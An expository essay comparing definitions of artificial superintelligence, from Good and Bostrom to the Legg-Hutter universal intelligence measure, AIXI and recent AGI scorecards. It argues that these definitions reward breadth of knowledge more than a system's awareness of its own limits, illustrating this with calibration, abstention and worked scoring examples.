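# What counts as artificial superintelligence: breadth of knowledge and knowing the limits of knowledge

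## The terms and the two ways of measuring

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. The term also covers the machines. A program that can only play chess is a narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks; Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, mentions "Strong AI" as another name for it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds people across virtually all cognitive domains. Authors disagree about which person an AGI has to match, or an ASI has to exceed, and on which tasks. They also disagree about how far an ASI has to exceed that person.

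Definitions of this kind measure how much a system can do, which is separate from whether it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. A machine could in principle do far more than people can and still be worse than them at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. How much each ability should count towards "super" depends a good deal on how one reads a few short definitions.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

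Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that authors still quote.

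Good used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument needs. A machine that designed machines better than any engineer but wrote bad poetry could start an intelligence explosion, yet it would fail Good's test, which covers all intellectual activities. According to Goertzel, the philosopher David Chalmers later made the related point that "intelligence" may well be a grab-bag of different capabilities, and that this doesn't weaken the argument as long as technology can keep improving some of the key ones. That seems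 right about whether an explosion could happen, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

The word "superintelligence" in its present sense comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among the fields he listed were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue). He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

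Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, gives a shorter definition, which most people now use. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) quotes it as covering any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version refers to "humans" rather than the best human brains, and it omits the earlier list of fields, which included general wisdom.

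That omission matters because general wisdom was the only item in either formula that came close to knowing one's own limits. In the same book Bostrom describes wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", and says that a society with more collective intelligence need not, by his definition, be any wiser. The phrase "cognitive performance" could still cover knowing one's limits, since Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, reports that Bostrom's account of intelligence includes recognising uncertainties and allowing for them in decisions. But the 2014 formula gives that ability no particular weight, because it counts as at most one domain among many.

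Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. The speed form can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement). In the same encyclopedia, Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines the quality form as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The collective form consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains, in the EA Forum's wording, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

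*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, explains the differences between the three forms by comparing them to baking. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The forms suit different work. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. A quality superintelligence could do things that people cannot do in practice at any speed, much as people do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom claims that each form could in time develop the technology for the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach.

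Wilks finds the scheme weak. He points out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. The gains in AI, he argues, came from better theories and algorithms and from larger capacity, while processor speed itself contributed little. He therefore sees no reason why a faster intelligence should become a better one. The calculator example does not really count against Bostrom's definition, because the speed form is a whole human mind running fast. Nor did Bostrom hold that speed turns into quality by itself. He thought a fast mind could do the research needed to improve quality. Neither of them settles the harder question of whether enough ordinary thinking, done quickly enough, can reach the ideas that only rare people have had.

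### Which people, which domains, how large a margin

These definitions use at least five different human standards of comparison. Good's is any man, however clever. In 1998 Bostrom's was the best human brains, and in 2014 it was humans, though Wilks quotes a looser preliminary wording from the 2014 book, "the best current human minds". The standard for the speed and quality forms is the typical human mind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write of systems whose capabilities far surpass "those of biological humanity as a whole".

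It makes a large difference whether a system is compared with individuals or with whole disciplines. A system could outperform every living physicist individually and still do worse than the discipline as a whole, in which thousands of specialists check one another's work. A system that only equalled the best person in each field would already have broader expertise than anyone who has ever lived, because the best chemist and the best diplomat are different people.

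The collective form of superintelligence is measured against any current cognitive system, which seems to include universities and companies as well as people. In a LessWrong discussion thread, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, one reader observed that this does not look like the usual definition, and that it appears to mean greatly outperforming the collective intelligences of the day, which have themselves been improving for a long time. On that reading, the standard rises as human institutions improve.

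The phrase "virtually all" allows some domains to be exceptions but doesn't specify how many. Sotos's diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence has 20 domains and puts the system ahead of people in 17 of them. He contrasts it with what he calls a savant, a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. The diagram treats the domains as equal, so 17 out of 20 could count as "virtually all" even if one of the other three were the ability to judge how reliable one's own answers are. The count also depends on how the domains are divided. If arithmetic were split into fifty domains and all of medicine counted as one, a calculator would be ahead of people in many domains.

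The margin is looser still. "Far surpass", "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" carry no number. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, offers a scale for performance inside a single domain, which at least separates cases that the adverbs run together:

- subhuman: worse than most people
- par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all people most of the time, and than most people all of the time
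- strongly superhuman: better than all people by a significant margin
- optimal: nobody could do better

The scale has "optimal" at the top because machines can't greatly exceed people at some tasks. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a person who plays correctly never loses. No machine could meet a definition of superintelligence that required a wide margin over people in every domain. Yudkowsky therefore defines superintelligence as either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain.

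The word has spread anyway. Google DeepMind proposed its own definition in 2026, based on average success across tasks, and a US order that year renamed artificial intelligence as a whole.

### Breadth

Breadth is the range of domains in which a system knows the answer or succeeds at the task. Its measure is the number of correct answers or completed tasks, and a higher number is better.

Bostrom's book gives an example of nearly pure breadth. He imagines Watson, the IBM machine that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a store of text as large as the Library of Congress. Bostrom writes, in a passage Wilks quotes, that such a system "knows much more than any human being and thinks vastly faster", and he counts it as at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks objects that Watson understood none of its texts. It applied well-honed question-answering techniques from the 1990s to a fixed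 collection of documents, and he attributes its victory largely to how quickly it could press the button.

Even if we set aside the dispute about understanding, a count of correct answers misses something. Suppose someone asks the enlarged machine a question whose answer is not in the library. The machine might give a fluent wrong answer, or it might report that it has no answer. Both responses score zero, but the difference matters to the person who asked, especially if they plan to act on the reply.

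### Awareness of limits

Awareness of limits is a system's ability to tell what it knows from what it does not, and to act on the difference. The best-known ancient statement of the idea is in Plato's *Apology of Socrates* (21d). Socrates questions a politician with a reputation for wisdom and concludes that neither of them knows anything worth knowing, though the other man thinks he does. Socrates thinks he is slightly better off because "I neither know nor think that I know". Philosophers call this attitude Socratic ignorance.

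Socrates would score nothing for knowing the limits of his knowledge if we counted only correct answers. Measuring this ability requires other quantities, and the easiest to observe is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

Two hypothetical systems get the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them, 70 right and 30 wrong. System B gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 45. A leads 70 to 50 if only correct answers count, but B leads 45 to 40 if each error subtracts a point.

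So whether A or B ranks higher depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error loses *c* points, A scores 70 − 30*c* and B scores 50 − 5*c*, and they tie when 25*c* = 20, or *c* = 0.8. A wrong answer in a pub quiz usually loses nothing, so A is the better partner. When the question is the dose of a dangerous drug, the harm from an error is far more than 0.8 times the value of a right answer, and most people would want B.

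A and B might even have the same knowledge. If B had to answer every question and guessed correctly on 20 of its 45 blanks, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, the same result as A. The two might differ only in what they do when unsure, and a count of correct answers gives a higher score to the one that guesses.

Abstention alone is easy to fake. A system that declined all 100 questions would make no errors, but it would be useless. The system should abstain on the right questions, which requires estimating how likely each of its answers is to be true.

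Calibration is the usual test of such estimates. It is agreement between stated confidence and success: of the claims that a system makes at 80% confidence, 80% are true, and the same holds at every other level that it uses. In symbols,

P(the claim is true | stated confidence is *p*) = *p*, for every *p* in use.

A system is overconfident if only 60% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. If 95% do, it is underconfident, which is also a fault because people will ignore answers they could have relied on.

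Calibration is not enough, however. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, and a forecaster who knows only this base rate announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. He is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days when he says 30%. But his forecasts are no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If we pick one rainy day and one dry day at random, his forecasts for the two are identical, so we would have only a 50% chance of guessing from them which was which.

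A second forecaster in the same town says 90% on 20 of the days and 15% on the other 80. It rains on 18 of her 90% days and 12 of her 15% days, 30 in all, so she is perfectly calibrated too. But when the test with a random rainy day and a random dry day is repeated, the rainy day is picked correctly from her forecasts about 79% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Her Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the first forecaster; lower is better. The two forecasters are equally well calibrated but differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to the cases that come true than to those that do not.

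System A could use the same trick. If it attached 70% confidence to each of its 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on the test, but its user would not know which 30 to check.

Calibration and abstention can both miss ignorance of possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. A mechanic might list three reasons why a car will not start, and give the battery 60%, the starter motor 30% and the fuel pump 10%. These add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a cause that is not on the list. His record may be excellent for years. Then a customer brings in a car with a software fault, and he is fully confident in a wrong diagnosis. He has no reason to abstain, because his confidence is not low. To guard against this, he would have to keep back some probability for "something else". He can estimate how much from how often past faults have surprised him, but he cannot work out from that what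 the something else will be.

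## Superintelligence as average success across all tasks

To replace "far surpass" or "greatly exceeds" with a number, one has to choose a set of tasks and decide how much each counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) chose every task that a computer could set. They collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts and summarized what these had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula that gives any agent a score between 0 and 1.

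### The formula

In this setting, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person at a keyboard. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Rewards work like treats in animal training, where the trainer can't explain the task in words.

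In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing zero heads or guessing two each wins a quarter of the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Seemingly any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

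The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those for which a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. Coin tossing belongs to E because a program can compute the odds, even though it can't compute the outcome. Chess also belongs to E, and as far as present physics shows, the real world does too.

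K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times, while a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because the shortest program almost always has to write them out. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

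Some weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't have equal shares. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already assume this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong.

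### Breadth in the score

The score sums success over all tasks, but how well it measures breadth depends heavily on the weights. For example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
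| Weighted total | | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The specialist, which does well in one environment and poorly in two, ties with the generalist, which does moderately well in all three. If the specialist earned 0.91 in the first environment, it would rank above the generalist. An unweighted average would give the generalist 0.6 and the specialist 0.43.

The specialist does well only because its one skill is in the simplest environment. If it earned 0.9 in the third environment and 0.2 in the other two, its total would fall by half, to 0.2625. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, is in roughly that position. Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. They rank it below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

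Very high scores do require some breadth. The maximum in the three-environment case is 0.875, and an agent that reached 0.8 would need at least 0.85 in the first environment, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. But the required minimum falls with each environment down the table, and the real sum includes infinitely many environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent could therefore fail in every environment above 100 bits and lose almost none of its score.

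### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described before he and Legg defined the measure. They present it as their example of a "super intelligent agent". AIXI treats each computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is and gives it a starting probability of 2^(−K(μ)), the same weight the environment has in the score. After every observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then predicts the results of each possible course of action under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

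If one hypothesis is two bits longer than another, it starts at a disadvantage of 4 to 1. If each new observation is twice as likely under the longer hypothesis, the two are level after two observations, and the longer one leads by 8 to 1 after five. AIXI therefore prefers simple explanations only until the evidence outweighs that preference.

No one can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in every case, and even if one could, the planning would take far too much computation. AIXI has the best weighted average across all tasks, but a specialised program can beat it on a particular task.

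At the other end of the scale, an agent that acts at random gets the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to fail. Legg and Hutter could not say where a person would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would score much better than some learning programs. This is a problem for a definition of superintelligence, because "super" means above human and the scale doesn't show where human level is.

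### The thresholds in *From AGI to ASI*

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places three kinds of system on one continuum, with AIXI as its upper end. The report comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Legg and Hutter are among its authors.

The report defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, a threshold taken from the "Competent" level of an earlier Google DeepMind scale. It predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because present systems far exceed people in some respects but are not yet general enough to count as AGI.

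Their bar for ASI is much higher. In virtually all domains of human activity, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be at least about ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to do better in a year or less than they could in 200,000 years of combined skilled work. Bostrom refused to count such large groups as superintelligences, but this definition uses them as the standard a superintelligence must beat. They say a system that only equalled human experts in every field would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

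The definition limits the human group to 2010 technology because people can do more with better textbooks and tools. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it. A group with 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. However, the fixed date also means that part of a machine's lead could come from newer tools. A research team with 2026 software might beat the 2010 group at some problems without being any cleverer.

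The report also considers and rejects a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. The report argues that this might be a much harder test, since people working with AI may be able to add something long after the AI has surpassed them. It also calls the name misleading, because even if people had no cognitive work left to contribute, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

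Genewein and colleagues say that they don't use the formula's score literally, but to justify treating intelligence as a continuum on which the exact position of the thresholds matters little. The thresholds are measured in people and years and apply to tasks of human interest, while the formula covers all computable tasks, most of which would interest nobody. An agent could therefore improve on one scale while getting worse on the other. Nobody can run the comparison with 20,000 experts, and Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence above the human level as an unsolved problem.

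The report is explicit that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and sets out six kinds of limit:

- physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation needs
- real time, since experiments on organisms or economies take as long as they take unless a simulation is good enough
- the manipulation of matter, which costs time and energy, and which cannot produce every arrangement that is logically possible
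- ignorance, meaning incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision
- computational complexity, which makes some problems impractical for any computer
- logic, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem

According to the paper, one can't easily use these limits to answer practical questions, such as whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The list includes ignorance as a restriction on what a system can predict and control. Whether the system recognises its own ignorance is a separate matter, which the definition of ASI doesn't mention.

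### Where ignorance enters

AIXI never assumes that it knows which environment it is in. It explores when it expects that what it learns will increase its reward, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough. Unlike the mechanic with his three causes, AIXI considers every computable cause from the beginning.

The class of environments that AIXI considers does not include AIXI itself, because AIXI is incomputable. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or recognise another AIXI in it. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work has extended the theory to agents that can reason about one another.

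The score, however, counts only rewards, so knowing what one doesn't know raises it only if that knowledge leads to better results. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up after 640 steps and leads from then on, so exploring is worthwhile only if the environment keeps giving rewards for longer than that.

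Legg and Hutter do think that good judgement matters more than success in a single case. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who answer yes get the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who hadn't seen the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer. Their sum mostly supports this, because a world with a special rule for the thirteenth note needs a longer program and so has less weight.

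Whether system A, the guesser, or system B, the abstainer, ranked higher depended on the penalty for errors. The sum includes quizzes with both small and large penalties, so an agent would beat both systems if it worked out which kind of quiz it was in and guessed or abstained accordingly. To that extent, a high score does require awareness of limits, or behaviour that looks like it. But the weight of each quiz depends on the length of its program, not on how much harm an error would do, and a program that deducts ten points for an error is hardly longer than one that deducts none.

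The score also can't distinguish awareness from behaviour that looks like it. Using a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score with a lookup table of what AIXI would do in the first *k* steps, provided *k* is large enough. Such an agent doesn't weigh hypotheses or have degrees of confidence. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this consequence, writing that they don't care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They argue similarly that the score includes understanding if it affects performance, and that understanding is of no practical concern if it doesn't.

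Defining superintelligence as average success across all environments is consistent with wanting to rank machines by what they achieve, but a user can't tell from that average how far to trust a single answer.

### Incomputability and the reference machine

Since K is incomputable, nobody can calculate any real system's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although in practice they can only check for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. On this view, it is better to keep the strict definition and look for better tests.

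The reply is a good one, and there has been some progress on tests. An earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, uses a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity to grade letter sequences by difficulty, and it gave plausible results when people took it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) concedes that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward, and proposes an approximation. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a given machine is superintelligent has to rely on a practical test, which again requires choosing a finite set of tasks.

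The second, more serious objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which theorists call the reference machine. Any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a limited number of bits. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the switch could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

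Because the bits are in an exponent, a fixed difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Even in the three-environment case, a machine that swapped the first and third weights would break the tie, leaving the generalist at 0.525 and cutting the specialist to 0.2625.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, when built for one reference machine, can score close to 0 on a measure that uses another, while other agents score close to 1. They imagine an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. The new reference machine is chosen to give this environment nearly all the weight. For a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

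Their other construction shows how AIXI can remain ignorant forever, even though it reasons perfectly from its own beliefs. They choose the machine so that AIXI begins with a strong belief that any departure from some fixed routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI keeps to the routine, it observes exactly what it would observe if the belief were false. The belief therefore never weakens, and AIXI never runs the experiment that would refute it, unless it comes to expect almost no reward from the routine. When predicting binary digits, for example, such an AIXI could be stuck with a routine that gets one digit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half.

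In pure prediction, a change of machine adds only a bounded number of errors, because the agent sees each digit whatever it guesses. An agent that has to act, however, learns only about the things it tries. One remedy is to add exploration for its own sake, but Leike and Hutter note that the best-known agent of this kind must take actions that it knows are very likely to be costly or dangerous.

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these reference machines are unnatural, but no one has managed to say what a natural one is. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily machines imitate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring the reference machine to have a short interpreter on some trusted machine only raises the same question about the trusted machine. Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that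 the remedy may be to train systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That is sensible engineering, but it ties the measure to our own world and interests, which the original formula was meant to avoid.

### Does Occam's razor justify the weights?

Even once the reference machine is settled, one can ask why simple environments should count for more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions with missing data, raise this question in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They argue that science shows simplicity and complexity side by side, with particles making up molecules and galaxies, and people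 making up families, firms and nations.

Part of this criticism is misplaced. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone has fixed the reference machine, though the choice of machine brings back the vagueness that Dominitz and Manski complain of. The galaxies are a weak example because K measures the length of the shortest program that generates a thing, and a short program with a few physical laws could produce a very intricate universe. They also object to picking one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. This is a fair criticism of much empirical research, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps all of those hypotheses and gives them different weights.

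The central charge is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter argue that people generally regard Occam's razor as rational, that intelligence tests reward it, and that an infinite set of environments rules out equal weights. The first two points show only that the razor is popular. The third proves less than the formula needs. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most ten environments can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.001 or more. Only finitely many environments lie below any given complexity, so beyond some point every complex environment must be improbable. But a distribution that gave 0.9 to a single thousand-bit environment would also meet that condition. The argument therefore doesn't show that the weight must halve with each added bit, or that the simpler of two particular environments must be more likely.

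Dominitz and Manski accept a different defence of simplicity, from the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. In statistical learning theory, preferring simple hypotheses can help a learner generalise from limited data, whether or not the truth is simple. This gives a learner a reason to use Occam's razor, but it doesn't justify evaluating the learner mainly on simple worlds.

The weights in the formula are therefore best understood as a choice about what to reward. Legg and Hutter come close to saying this when they write that the measure should, on average, reward agents for applying Occam's razor correctly. Someone who cared more about medicine than about short programs could choose different weights, which would rank agents differently. Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from the possibilities a decision maker can't rule out, and ask what would be reasonable to do when no one knows how likely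 each one is.

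## Superintelligence as a high score across human abilities

If the weights in a measure of intelligence reflect a choice about what to reward, one obvious option is to reward what people can do. Two widely cited scorecards do this. One ranks a machine among human adults on each task. The other adds up the machine's points on versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. Unlike the Legg-Hutter formula, both can be used to score a real system.

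### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The table gives the paper's levels and some of its examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
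|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none as of 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none as of 2023 |
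| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none as of 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | artificial superintelligence; none as of 2023 |

From Level 2 up, the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Bostrom imagined Watson being enlarged into a weak superintelligence, but on this scale Watson is only a Competent narrow system.

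An ASI is therefore a system that outperforms every person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by requiring an ASI to beat large groups of experts. Level 5 doesn't specify a margin, so it includes both a system that narrowly beats the best person in each field and one that is a thousand times better.

To be rated at a level, a general system must reach it on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall. If "most" means more than half, a system's performance on its worst tasks doesn't affect its rating, and a machine that was superhuman at nine tasks out of ten and hopeless at the tenth would count as superintelligent.

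However, the paper also treats metacognition, which is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, as a prerequisite for generality, and the percentiles don't reflect this condition. Its two examples are learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help. Knowing when to ask is a form of awareness of one's limits, so a machine that never asked would seem to fail the condition, however many tasks it did well. But the levels don't include a standard for how often a system should ask, or a way to compare it with people in this respect. Morris and colleagues note that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard set of benchmark tasks.

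### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

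According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They made the scorecard's ten categories from the rest. Each category is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two language models from OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Language models are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it, though GPT-5 also handles images and sound.

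| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
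| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scorecard is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a new system, but two graders may reach different totals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used the 2025 scores. Those scores cover two older models and are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

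The scale ends at human level, so a machine that knew ten times as much as any educated adult would still get only 10 points for knowledge. For superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition instead. Someone could raise the standard for each ability until only a superintelligence would pass, but they would still have to decide how to combine the ten results and how much each should count.

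Breadth of knowledge has its own category. Memory retrieval is another, and 4 of its 10 points are for avoiding hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a language model presents as fact. The other 6 are for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil. One sample question on hallucination is what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. The right answer is that he never campaigned there. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0 of the 4 points. A system that hallucinated as badly but was perfect at everything else would score 96 out of 100.

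Under these weights, System A, which guesses, would score higher than System B, which abstains. Suppose a grader awarded the knowledge points in proportion to right answers and the hallucination points in proportion to answers that were not wrong. With 70 right and 30 wrong out of 100, A would get 7 points for knowledge and 2.8 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 9.8. With 50 right and 5 wrong, B would get 5 and 3.8, a total of 8.8. An error loses 0.4 times as many points as a right answer gains. A and B would tie only if that ratio were 0.8, which would require hallucination to be worth 8 points instead of 4.

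### The rule for combining scores

The total is an average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Other rules, such as the geometric mean, allow less of this. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. In the following table, each ability has a score out of 100.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
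| Ten abilities at 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nine abilities at 66.7 and one at 0 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 |

An average makes sense when abilities can make up for one another. For example, a student with a poor memory who reads quickly can look things up again. When a job needs every ability, a geometric mean is more accurate, because a surgeon with excellent knowledge but no hand control can't operate.

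Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits the geometric mean better than the sum they use. But they warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. A model that can't store memories can keep a very long text in view and reread it. This works for tasks that take an afternoon, but they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them, which hides the unreliability as long as the search works.

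The geometric mean has its own faults. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 both a score of 0, although GPT-5 did better on seven abilities and worse on none. It is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. One lenient grader could raise GPT-5's score for memory storage from 0 to 1 out of 100, which would raise its geometric mean from 0 to about 39 but its average only from 57 to 57.1.

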